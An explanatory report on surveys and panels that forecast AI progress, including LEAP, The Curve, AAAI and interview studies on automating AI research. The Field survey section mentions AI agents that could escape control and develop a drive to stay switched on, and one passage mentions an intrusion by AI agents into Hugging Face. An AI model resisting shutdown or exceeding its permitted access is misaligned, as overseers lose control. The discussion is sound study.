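*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research. Kapoor held a joint session with its lead author, and they agreed that the coding tasks AI can handle alone might quadruple in size within a year, and that there is a large gap between laboratory progress and real-world use. They disagreed about recursive self-improvement, which Kapoor's side considers a long way off if it ever happens, so their forecasts differ much more for the next decade than for the next year.

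Sabrina Ross, a policy director at Meta, writes in Second Thoughts' *Reflections on The Curve* that people who fear AI and people who are excited about it often start from the same facts but differ in their "sense of pace, control, and trust".

### The Curve a year later

The evidence from October 2026 is one person's account rather than a poll. In *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, Pariser (2026) warns that he saw only a small part of the conference and that his own interests shaped what he noticed. Much of the conference was under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

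One of the speakers he names is Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. She described a "minimum viable superintelligence" that could handle text, images and other kinds of data, work alone for long periods, and keep learning and improving. It would be much better than all humans at many things, but might still struggle to braid a child's hair or learn a partner dance. Toner expected it "soon", perhaps in 5 to 10 years, and didn't think it required an extraordinary breakthrough.

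Counting from October 2026, Toner's dates are 2031 to 2036, the same range as the middle half of the answers in the summit survey. But her milestone is a system that is superhuman at many things and could still leave much physical work to people, while the summit's definition requires machines that can do more than 90% of jobs.

A forecast of 5 to 10 years was cautious at this conference, where many people expected superintelligence sooner. Toner herself remarked that "long timelines aren't what they used to be". One panel began with a scenario for 2027 in which AI agents write most of the code early in the year, run most of the experiments by mid-year and set the research agenda by the end of the year. Pariser writes that most people he spoke to seemed to accept this timeline, and thought the cycle would begin within three to six months unless something changed.

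The premise of a second panel was that clearly superhuman AI would be in use by the third quarter of 2027. This is weaker evidence of what people expected, because panellists can discuss a premise without believing it.

Opinion at The Curve seems to have moved a long way in a year. In 2025, people had described recursive self-improvement as a few years off or more, and many of those with the shortest forecasts had recently pushed them back. The same observer attended both conferences, which makes the comparison better than one between two different people's impressions. But he may have spoken to different kinds of people each time, and the hosts drew up a new guest list. The Golden Gate Institute for AI's page for the 2026 event, *The Curve*, describes it as "invite-only", with a "curated mix" of participants from AI companies, government, universities and elsewhere. Unless the organisers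 put the same question to returning guests, it is impossible to tell how much of the shift came from people changing their minds rather than from a different mix of people.

### Founders and investors at Cerebral Valley

The Cerebral Valley AI Summit took place in San Francisco in November 2025, less than six weeks after that year's Curve and across the bay from it, but its audience was very different. Heath (2025) reports in *What insiders anonymously think about the AI race* that more than 300 people answered an anonymous survey, most of them founders of AI companies, followed by investors, other industry professionals and journalists.

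The event drew a little over 300 guests, according to *AI Leaders Tout Agents & Wave Off Bubble Fears* (Renbarger, Weber and Dotan, 2025). If both counts are about right, nearly everyone replied, compared with 15% for the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Such a high response rate would make the poll a good guide to the views of attendees, but no better a guide to those of AI researchers, few of whom were there.

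Only one of the seven questions was about AGI. Under an agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, an independent committee of experts would decide when AGI had arrived, and the survey asked in what year the committee would declare it. The most common answer was 2030, which isn't necessarily the median. If the answers were spread over many years, 2030 could have come first with a fifth of the votes, and most respondents could have expected an earlier or a later date.

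The question was also about a committee's decision, which could come years after the technology arrived or before most people would accept the label. When Heath wrote about the results, neither company had said who would be on the committee or how it would decide. A respondent could have been confident about the pace of AI progress without knowing what the committee would do.

Heath took the answer as a possible sign that the audience lacked faith in rapid progress, though he acknowledged that the committee complicated matters. His reading shows how much people's sense of what is slow depends on the company they keep. Five years can sound pessimistic to people who hear founders speak about AI every week, but a declaration of AGI in 2030 would be early by the standards of respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey, who gave HLMI an even chance only by 2047.

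In Newcomer's *12 Videos from CVAI*, the organisers also remark that their bullish audience was more restrained when it could answer the survey anonymously. They give the example of OpenAI's annual revenue, which the company expected to reach $20 billion by the end of 2025. The median respondent predicted $30 billion by the end of 2026, a smaller rise than some speakers' enthusiasm would suggest.

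Anonymity may well have made people more candid, but this comparison doesn't prove it, because the bullish statements came from the few people on stage and the forecasts came from the whole audience. The speakers might have given bullish answers in private too. To measure the effect, the organisers would have to ask the same people the same question both on stage and anonymously.

People also talked about different things at the two gatherings. Heath reports that AGI barely came up at Cerebral Valley, where most interviews were about business. At The Curve, one attendee tried to stay out of arguments about AI timelines, but the others in his conversation overruled him and he eventually walked away.

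Newcomer's *CVAI London* describes an anonymous survey of 57 attendees at the next Cerebral Valley summit, held in London in mid-2026. In the survey, 51% thought AI was in a bubble that wouldn't burst that year, and another 5% thought the bubble was about to burst. These answers don't show how fast attendees expected AI to progress, because an investor can believe that AI companies are overvalued and still expect the technology to advance quickly. On stage, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the AI company Cohere, said that AGI had probably arrived already.

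### Why a chosen room tends to agree

One reader of the summit results argued that the survey would exclude many people who expect AGI to arrive late, even if the organisers never asked about forecasts when choosing whom to invite, for two reasons. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away has less reason to make a career of preventing an AI catastrophe, and so is less likely to be invited to a summit about it. People who worry about the harms AI already causes often call themselves AI ethicists and go to other meetings. The same concern applies to the early polls at AGI conferences, since people choose their own field, but at an invitation-only meeting the organisers also choose who attends.

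A made-up example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, and those who expect AGI sooner are more likely to attend a particular meeting.

| Expected wait for AGI | In the field | Chance of attending | At the meeting | Share of the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 200 | 20% | 40 | 69% |
| 10 to 25 years | 300 | 5% | 15 | 26% |
| 25 to 50 years | 300 | 1% | 3 | 5% |
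| Over 50 years | 200 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

At this meeting, 69% of people expect AGI within ten years, compared with 20% of the field. That is close to the result at the real summit, where 73% gave AGI an even chance of arriving by the end of 2035. If everyone in the field had been equally likely to attend, the same result would have meant that about 69% of the field agreed. Since nobody knows how likely different researchers are to attend a real gathering, we can't tell from a poll like this whether 20% or 69% of the field agrees. Inviting more people in the same way wouldn't help, because it would measure the same unrepresentative group more precisely.

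The AI Impacts surveys have selection effects too, but AI Impacts invited published authors regardless of their opinions, and the answers were much more spread out. All 59 dates in the summit survey fall within 18 years. Among respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey who named years for a 50% chance of HLMI, the middle 70% alone covered 43 years.

Part of that contrast arises because forecasts of a nearby event have less room to differ, so ratios give a fairer comparison. At the summit, the middle half of forecasts ran from five to ten years away, a ratio of about two. Among the authors, the ratio was seven for the middle 70% and, by a rough calculation, about three and a half for the middle half. The authors still disagreed more, but the difference is smaller in ratios than in years.

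Attendees at invitation-only gatherings also influence each other, read the same memos, follow the same forecasters and react to the same events. At The Curve in 2026, for example, Pariser had the impression that an intrusion by OpenAI's agents into the AI platform Hugging Face had been a turning point in people's thinking. If any two attendees' forecasting errors have a correlation of just 0.1, then 59 forecasts contain about as much information as nine independent ones.

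The summit respondents may still be right. Many of them think about the future of AI for a living, whereas only 7.6% of the 2023 authors had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. They may also hear about new systems before most academics do. If they know more, their early dates deserve extra weight. But they could agree either because they are well informed or because the organisers invited like-minded people, and their agreement alone doesn't show which.

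Disagreement among invited guests is more informative than agreement. The summit's guests shared a concern about existential risk, yet their estimates of that risk ranged from 5% to 95%. Selecting people for a shared concern should normally bring their answers closer together, so it can't easily explain a gap that wide. This argument is weaker for The Curve, whose hosts deliberately invite rival camps. A host who invites equal numbers from each side could produce an evenly divided group even if nine in ten people in the field agree.

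## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

LEAP's organisers also choose whom to invite, but they have tried to recruit people who disagree. They asked experts to recommend two people they would probably agree with and two they would probably disagree with. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that they want to map the full range of views among the experts policymakers are most likely to consult.

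A one-off survey of conference authors can show that forecasts are far apart, but it's a poor way to find out why they differ or whether the same people still disagree a year later. LEAP's organisers have surveyed the same people about once a month since June 2025 and plan to continue for at least three years. Each survey, or wave, has five or six questions, and panelists explain their answers in writing. Experts wrote more than 460,000 words of explanation in the first three waves.

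Most of the questions are about outcomes that can be measured later, such as the share of American ride-hailing trips that driverless cars provide. The organisers tell panelists in advance how each answer will be decided. This should prevent some of the confusion that vague milestones caused in earlier surveys, but the organisers still had to drop a question about AI tutoring in schools because panelists had interpreted it in opposite ways.

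### Who is on the panel

The table shows where the organisers looked for panelists and how many completed at least one of the first three surveys.

| Group | Main sources | Panelists |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | Highly cited authors; lead authors of top-rated papers at NeurIPS and ICLR | 76 |
| Industry staff | Contributors to leading language models; technical staff at heavily funded AI companies | 76 |
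| Economists | Highly cited authors on technology and growth; a standing panel of prominent US economists | 68 |
| Policy researchers | Research staff at think tanks that work on AI | 119 |
| Superforecasters | A list kept by the company Good Judgment | 60 |
| Public | Especially engaged participants in the institute's earlier studies | 1,400 |

The first four groups make up the 339 experts. The organisers' own lists for these groups contained about 4,000 people, of whom 280 (7%) completed a survey. The other experts presumably came through recommendations and similar routes. The response rate was about 11% for policy researchers but only 3.5% for industry staff. The 2023 AI Impacts survey had a response rate of 15%, but it was a single survey that took the median respondent 16 minutes, while the median LEAP expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

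Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys. The organisers also offer prizes for accurate forecasts, with scoring rules that give people the best expected score when they report what they really believe. Conference surveys usually pay everyone the same amount, if they pay at all, so a respondent loses nothing by exaggerating to make a point.

The people who joined the panel differed from those invited. Twenty-eight percent had ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at a leading AI lab, compared with 18%. Murphy and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, so each lab employee counts roughly twice as much as they otherwise would. They also give the four types of expert equal weight.

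Weighting barely changed the median forecasts, which suggests that the mix of panelists isn't distorting the results much. But weighting can't correct for differences of opinion within a category. If the lab employees who joined expect slower progress than the colleagues who ignored the invitation, giving their answers more weight makes the problem worse.

Some experts also drop out of the panel. The number completing a survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, then by only 4% between the second and third.

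### Combining the answers

For most measurable quantities, panelists give a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile forecast. For example, one of the first questions was what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. A panelist thinks there is a 25% chance that the true share will be below their 25th percentile, a 50% chance that it will be below their 50th percentile (their median), and a 75% chance that it will be below their 75th percentile.

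The organisers fit a smooth curve to each person's three figures and average the curves, much as AI Impacts does with dates. The median expert forecast for the work-hours question was 18%. The table shows three easily confused ranges around that forecast.

| Range | Low | High | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle half of experts' medians | 9% | 30% | Disagreement between people |
| Median of experts' 25th and 75th percentiles | 9% | 28% | Uncertainty within a typical forecast |
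| Middle half of the combined curve | 7.3% | 34.6% | Both together |

Disagreement accounted for 47% of the variance of the combined curve, and uncertainty within individual forecasts accounted for the other 53%. Across all the questions in the first three waves that allowed this calculation, the split was 51% disagreement and 49% uncertainty. If the experts all agreed but each remained as unsure as now, the combined curve would have about half the variance.

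For the public, disagreement accounted for 63% of the variance. Relative to the disagreement within each group, the public was therefore more confident than the experts, although it presumably knew less about AI.

These percentages depend partly on the curves. Panelists give no figures below their 25th percentile or above their 75th, so the organisers have to assume how half of each person's probability is distributed. The variance is also sensitive to extreme values. The two ranges taken directly from the answers are more reliable, and for work hours they are almost equally wide.

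Panelists also see background information before they answer. For the question about work hours, they saw an estimate that AI was already assisting 2% of hours. A later version of the same study revised this to around 4.1%. Showing everyone the same figure probably pulls their forecasts closer together. The remaining disagreement is less likely to be due to some panelists not having seen the data.

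### Will AI help solve a Millennium Prize Problem?

In the summer of 2025, LEAP's organisers asked for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's six remaining prize problems. The institute chose seven unsolved problems in 2000 as the most important in mathematics and offered a prize for each, but mathematicians had solved only one by the time of the survey. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, collected between 18 August and 15 September.

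The table shows the experts' answers. A quarter of them answered at or below the lower-quartile figure, a quarter at or above the upper-quartile figure, and a tenth at or above the figure in the last column.

| By the end of | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 10% | 20% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 65% |
| 2040 | 30% | 60% | 81% | 95% |

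At the other extreme, the most sceptical tenth of experts put the chance by 2040 at 10% or less. (Murphy and colleagues give this figure as 15%.)

The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would help solve a problem by 2040, but the forecasts varied widely. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 80% or higher, and another quarter put it below one in three. The most optimistic tenth were close to certain that AI would help, while the most pessimistic tenth were close to certain that it wouldn't.

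In the written answers, optimists often cited Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the problems. Sceptics mostly ignored this or dismissed it as corporate publicity. One quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June that AI was still very far from contributing anything serious.

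Both sides also knew that AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Optimists took this as a sign of rapid progress towards research mathematics. A mathematician on the panel replied that a gifted student can solve an Olympiad problem in an afternoon using known techniques, while a mathematician can spend a whole career on a Millennium problem without solving it.

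This reflected a disagreement about what the remaining problems required. Many optimists thought improved versions of existing language models would be enough, especially alongside human mathematicians and software that checks proofs. They pointed out that mathematics suits AI because a computer can verify the answer. Many sceptics expected a solution to need new concepts and thought language models could only recombine old ones. Some said a solution would require an entirely new kind of AI system.

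Sceptics were also more likely to mention the record of one solution in 25 years. Most optimists either didn't discuss it or argued that AI had made it irrelevant. One panelist treated 60% as an upper limit because they doubted whether mathematicians or machines could solve these problems at all.

Some of the spread came largely from the question's wording and the prize's rules rather than from views about AI's abilities. Optimists tended to think "substantially assist" covered anything that meaningfully sped up human work, while sceptics tended to read it more strictly. One sceptic noted that the organisers' rules required a contribution "likely not producible without AI". Many sceptics also pointed out that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, so they thought a positive result by 2027 or 2030 was almost impossible. An expert could have given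 a low figure for 2027 for this reason while expecting AI to produce a proof the following month. The waiting period can't explain much of the disagreement about 2040.

The survey doesn't show how much each reason contributed to the 51-point gap between the quartiles. The organisers describe most reasons as common or rare without counting them, and people may choose a number first and find reasons for it afterwards. But several sceptics discussed recent progress in detail and drew a different conclusion, so the gap can't be explained simply by sceptics not having heard about it.

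### Differences between the groups

All the groups gave similar forecasts for the Millennium question, and the four types of expert gave similar forecasts for nearly every question. Murphy and colleagues compared each pair of expert groups on 68 forecasts related to the speed of AI progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20.

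This counts against the popular idea that economists are sceptical about AI and industry staff are enthusiastic. It's weaker evidence about frontier companies, because only 20 of the 76 industry panelists worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The groups are also small enough for modest differences to go undetected.

Members of the public expected slower progress than experts in 71% of the 68 forecasts and faster progress in 21%. Superforecasters' predictions were indistinguishable from experts' in 69%, and where they differed, superforecasters usually expected less progress. One of the larger gaps concerned the share of US ride-hailing trips that driverless cars would provide in 2030.

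| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Public | 5% | 12% | 29% |
| Superforecasters | 3% | 8% | 25% |

Even here, the 12-point gap between the expert and superforecaster medians is much smaller than the 30-point range covering the middle half of expert forecasts. A randomly chosen expert would have a higher forecast than a randomly chosen superforecaster a little over two-thirds of the time.

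On most questions, the groups overlap even more. Averaged over the 68 forecasts and ignoring ties, a randomly chosen expert would expect faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time, and faster progress than a randomly chosen superforecaster about 55% of the time. If the groups were identical, both figures would be 50%. Whether someone is an expert is therefore a very weak predictor of how fast they expect AI to progress, and which kind of expert they are is an even weaker one.

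Superforecasters sometimes expect more from AI than experts do. Their median forecast was that AI-discovered drugs would account for 45% of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, compared with 25% for experts and 15% for the public. Experts disagreed widely on this question too, with a quarter of them forecasting 10% or less and another quarter 50% or more.

### The slow, moderate and rapid scenarios

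The first wave included a broader question about AI in 2030. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress and predicted what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each one best matched what had happened. The table summarises parts of the descriptions and gives the average expert prediction. The organisers published the figures for slow and rapid progress, and the moderate figure is 100% minus their sum.

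| Scenario | Software | Research | Driving | Predicted share of panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI can do about half of freelance jobs that take a person eight hours | AI writes good literature reviews but rarely solves hard problems | No car can drive itself everywhere | 28% |
| Moderate | AI can do almost all freelance jobs that take up to five days | AI-run labs with human assistants rapidly improve existing technologies | Robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can | 49% |
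| Rapid | No human freelancer can outperform AI | AI does years of research in days, weeks or months | Robotaxis are 99.9% safer than human drivers | 23% |

Murphy and colleagues first published these results as probabilities. They wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one.

A reader commenting on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's launch post, objected that panelists had predicted vote shares, which aren't probabilities. In a close election with good polling, for example, a candidate forecast to get 55% of the vote could have a 90% chance of winning.

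Suppose one panelist is sure that AI in 2030 will be hard to classify and that 23% of the panel will call its progress "rapid". Another sees a 23% chance of a breakthrough that would lead everyone to choose "rapid", and thinks that otherwise nobody will. On average, both expect 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". But the first sees no chance of "rapid" winning the vote, while the second sees a 23% chance.

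The critic was right, and the institute changed the wording after another writer, who posts as titotal, also raised the issue. The launch post now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario, and 28% the slow one.

If panelists reported the average share they expected, the corrected figure of 23% is still the chance that a panelist picked at random in 2030 will choose "rapid". It also means that the average expert's probability of at least half the panel choosing "rapid" could be anything from zero to 46%. Anyone who gave that outcome a higher chance would have to expect an average share above 23%, because half of 46% is 23%.

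The same commenter had complained that the results left out the words "best matching". Panelists had to choose one of three scenarios, so they would presumably choose "slow" if AI hardly improved. Yet the slow scenario includes household robots that can load a dishwasher with occasional human help. Murphy and colleagues originally summarised it as progress that would "plateau at close-to-current levels", which describes it poorly. The 28% combines votes for modest but real advances with votes for almost none.

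The correction also weakens one of the paper's main arguments. Murphy and colleagues used the 23% figure to show that experts expected much slower progress than the leaders of AI companies, some of whom predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Their conclusion is probably still right. The middle half of experts predicted that 10% to 30% of the panel would choose "rapid", and someone as confident as the leaders should have predicted far more. But a direct question about dates is a better way to test whether experts expect slower progress than the leaders do.

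### When the panel expects AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute asked that question in wave 8, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and published the results on 2 June. It defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
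- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Panelists gave the probability that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. They then gave dates for this, assuming it would happen. The median expert put the probability at 80% and gave a median date of 2050. Superforecasters also had a median probability of 80%, with a median date of 2047.

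The institute summarised this as a median forecast that AGI will occur by 2050, which leaves out the 20% chance that it won't be recognised this century. Multiplying the median answers together gives a rough idea of the difference.

| By the year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

On this calculation, the overall chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. The exact year is uncertain, because the expert with the median probability may not have given the median date.

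The years 2039 and 2065 are the medians of experts' own early and late dates, so the 26-year gap between them reflects how unsure a typical expert is, not how much experts disagree.

The date is also later than it might look beside earlier surveys, because LEAP's definition of AGI leaves out physical work. HLMI includes it, and the combined forecast from AI Impacts respondents in 2023 gave HLMI an even chance by 2047. LEAP's definition is stricter in other ways, though. The system must be on sale and must beat very good professionals, and most of the panel must agree that it does, which people might argue about for years after the technology arrived.

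The gap between LEAP and the Summit on Existential Security is harder to explain in the same way. Two months before wave 8, the median respondent at the Summit gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do more than 90% of all jobs, including physical ones, by 2033. LEAP's high bar for performance and its vote could account for some of the 17-year difference, but probably for less than the difference in respondents does.

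### Following the same people

The institute moved on to other subjects after wave 8. Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, was about risks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gives 70%. Wave 10 covered possible benefits, according to the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

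Wave 8 was the first to repeat an earlier question. In the summer of 2025 and again nine months later, panelists gave probabilities for how much AI would matter by 2040 on the technological Richter scale, the same scale that attendees at The Curve marked with pins. The table gives the average expected level for people who took part both times.

| Group | Wave 1 | Wave 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
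| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters' forecasts moved about twice as far as experts' did, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups. Experts also agreed more about the most likely outcome, with the share who gave the highest probability to level 8, a "technology of the century" such as electricity, rising from 38% to 53%.

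The averages changed only slightly, but some individual forecasts changed more. The institute reports that 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level. Two surveys of different people would have shown a slight rise in the average, but not that more than a tenth of participants had substantially lowered their forecasts.

Some of these panelists may not have changed their minds. Conference authors gave very different dates for HLMI when the answer format changed, and a LEAP panelist who has no settled view of 2040 might also give a different answer on a different day. The organisers could measure this by repeating a question after a few weeks in which little has happened in AI. If about a quarter of panelists still changed their answers by more than a level, most of the change between waves 1 and 8 would probably be noise.

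## Why researchers expect different speeds

In explaining their forecasts about the Millennium problems, optimists on the LEAP panel mostly thought better versions of existing language models would be enough, while many sceptics expected a solution to need something new. Researchers are divided in a similar way over AI progress in general. Several studies have recorded their reasons, and others have tested whether argument brings the two sides closer.

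### Doubts about current methods

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, or AAAI (2025), published a panel report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people from the association's wider community. Sixty-seven percent worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, about a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. Seventy-six percent of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches", which means building similar systems with more data and computing power, was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

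Probably fewer than 475 people answered this question, because respondents chose which of the report's topics to comment on. A little over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in the physical world). The percentages for ethics and safety are consistent with 160 people answering. If the AGI questions drew similar numbers, about 150 to 260 people answered them, and the 76% is roughly 110 to 200 people. That is enough to establish a clear majority among those who chose to comment on AGI, but this group may not be typical of the association.

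News coverage changed the meaning of the result. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, narrowed the question to language models, although respondents were asked about every current approach. Fortune (2025) contrasted the result with the predictions of company leaders such as Dario Amodei, who had said AGI "could come as early as 2026", but the survey question was about a method rather than a date.

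A researcher can doubt that scaling will produce AGI and still expect AGI soon. Suppose two researchers both see a 20% chance that scaling will produce AGI by 2040. If it doesn't, the first sees a 75% chance that a new method will succeed by then, and the second sees a 10% chance. The first researcher's overall probability of AGI by 2040 is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 80%, and the second's is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 28%. Both would probably have answered "unlikely" to the AAAI survey's question about scaling.

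It also isn't obvious what counts as a current approach. The AAAI report mentions "large reasoning models" as a line of research that addresses the weaknesses of ordinary language models. Some respondents may have counted these as current technology and others as the new idea that the field needed.

Of the respondents who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought that symbolic techniques, an older approach that uses explicit rules and logic, would have to make up at least half of any system with human-level reasoning. Researchers were already combining these techniques with machine learning, so this view doesn't imply that human-level reasoning is far off.

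### AI as a tool or an agent

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) provides some evidence on whether researchers who have doubts about method also expect later dates. The survey asked AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 (about 10%) replied. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship programme in which Field carried out the study.

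Field defined AGI as AI that outperforms the best human scientists at scientific and technical research, but did not ask respondents when they expected it. The survey statement closest to a question about timing was "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", which 42% agreed with. Only 27% agreed that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI.

People who doubted existing methods were more likely to call AGI too distant to worry about. However, the correlation was only −0.31, so opinions about methods accounted for about 10% of the variation in answers about distance. Opinions about methods might be more strongly linked to the dates people expect, because their answers about distance also depend on what they think is worth worrying about. Someone who expects AGI in forty years could reasonably agree or disagree that it is too distant to worry about.

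Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that people overstate catastrophic risks. People in the second saw advanced AI as an agent that could escape control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself. The first group was also more likely to want AGI soon.

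The two groups differed in how well they knew the ideas of AI safety research. One is instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Field's abstract states that only 21% of respondents had heard of it, but the detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. The term "scalable oversight" refers to methods of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Among people who knew the term well, 15% thought we could always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others.

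Field suggests that scepticism about risk may come more from unfamiliarity with this research than from disagreement with it. The cause could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The ten or so safety researchers, who both knew the terms and worried about the risks, could have produced much of the correlation. Field also gave each respondent one of four short articles, chosen at random, and then presented the nine statements again. Opinions hardly changed, which doesn't support the idea that sceptics are just unaware of the arguments, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test.

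Familiarity explains even less of the disagreement about speed. Among the roughly 80 people who answered both questions, the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling AGI too distant was −0.14, which isn't statistically significant. The correlation was stronger (+0.28) for Markov random fields, an established statistical technique. People who knew it well were more inclined to think AGI was far away. This correlation may be due to chance, because Field tested many of them.

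In this group, at least, wanting AGI soon was also almost unrelated to thinking it was close (the correlation's absolute value was 0.09).

### Company researchers and academics

Interviews can draw out reasons that a list of statements would miss. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 people, found through published papers, conference workshops, personal contacts and recommendations. Of the 25 interviewed, seven worked at frontier AI companies (here OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), four had left such companies, and nine were academics, including five PhD students. The other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

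The interviews were about AI systems that help develop frontier AI. Most participants expected similar early stages. Seventeen described AI first becoming very good at programming, then working more independently, and eventually making scientific discoveries. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

The 25 participants in the interviews discussed in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) disagreed about whether existing trends would lead to AI that could match human AI researchers. Of the 21 who clearly addressed the question, 12 expected scaling to continue until that point. That is a much higher proportion than in the AAAI survey, but 11 of the 25 participants were current or former frontier-company staff, and matching AI researchers may be easier than reaching AGI, which the AAAI survey asked about.

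Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path through gradual improvement. Academics held a wider range of views, and several thought fundamental obstacles remained. There were exceptions in both groups. One professor said of PhD students' work, "I don't see any obstacle to automating them", while one company researcher objected to the idea that self-improvement would begin suddenly, and expected gradual change.

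Participants offered several explanations for the divide, including private evidence. Company staff see new models before anyone else does, and some had watched predicted obstacles disappear several times. A former company researcher thought this first-hand experience was the main difference. Early access alone can't explain much, however, because outsiders can use most new models within months, and the disagreements last longer than that. Having been surprised repeatedly could have a more lasting effect, but former company researchers had that experience too, and their views were mixed.

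Incentives influence both groups. Sceptical participants pointed out that companies answer to investors and gain from exaggerating their prospects. Academics answer to reviewers and colleagues, and one PhD student said that anyone who raised the subject of an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The AAAI report traces this attitude to several "winters", when funding and interest collapsed after researchers had promised too much, and the AI community learned to avoid speculating about the future.

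Participants also mentioned that researchers who expect fast progress often leave universities for the companies, which would create a gap between the two groups' forecasts even if working at a company changed nobody's mind. The same selection effect makes the early dates from AGI conferences hard to interpret.

Participants may also have expected different speeds because they were thinking of different tasks. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and often expected having good ideas to be harder for AI. The professor who saw no obstacle was thinking of a vast automated search through the settings that affect a model's performance. A PhD student who doubted that current language models could do the most important work was thinking of ideas that change the direction of the field, which even experts struggle to recognise in advance. These two could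 agree about what AI can do today and still disagree about how close it is to replacing researchers.

The evidence that the divide exists is limited. Field and colleagues did not choose participants at random, only one person developed the categories for analysing the transcripts, and an AI model, Claude, classified participants' positions for the comparisons between groups. LEAP, which had a much larger panel, found few differences between academic computer scientists and industry staff, though most of its industry panelists worked outside the leading AI companies. In Field's 2025 survey, industry staff were slightly more doubtful than academics that existing methods could produce AGI. If the divide is real, it probably separates a few frontier companies from everyone else, including the rest of the industry.

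Differences between countries may also depend on the question asked. A professor in China told the interviewers that people there don't think an intelligence explosion is possible. Yet respondents from China in the 2016 AI Impacts survey expected HLMI decades earlier than those from the United States. People can expect machines to match human workers fairly soon without expecting the machines to improve themselves at an accelerating rate.

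### Whether AI research feeds on itself

Much of the disagreement about speed is about what happens once AI can do AI research. Almost everyone in the interviews accepted that AI can help to improve AI. Field writes in the essay that the contested part of "recursive self-improvement" is "recursive", meaning whether each improvement makes the next one come faster. Field also writes that the interviewees don't disagree about whether this is possible, but according to the paper, two clearly rejected it and 16 expressed doubts about explosive growth at some point.

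To see why this matters so much, suppose AI systems design each new generation of AI, and the first takes a year. The table shows how long ten generations would take if each took a fixed proportion of the time the previous one did.

| Time per generation, compared with the one before | Time for ten generations |
|---|---|
| 80% | 4.5 years |
| 100% | 10 years |
| 110% | 16 years |

In the first row, each generation speeds up the next. In the last row, the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than AI's ability to find them. Three researchers, each holding the view in one row, would agree about the first year but disagree by more than a decade about when the tenth generation arrives. Nobody has measured the figure for fully automated research, so we can't tell from past data which view is right.

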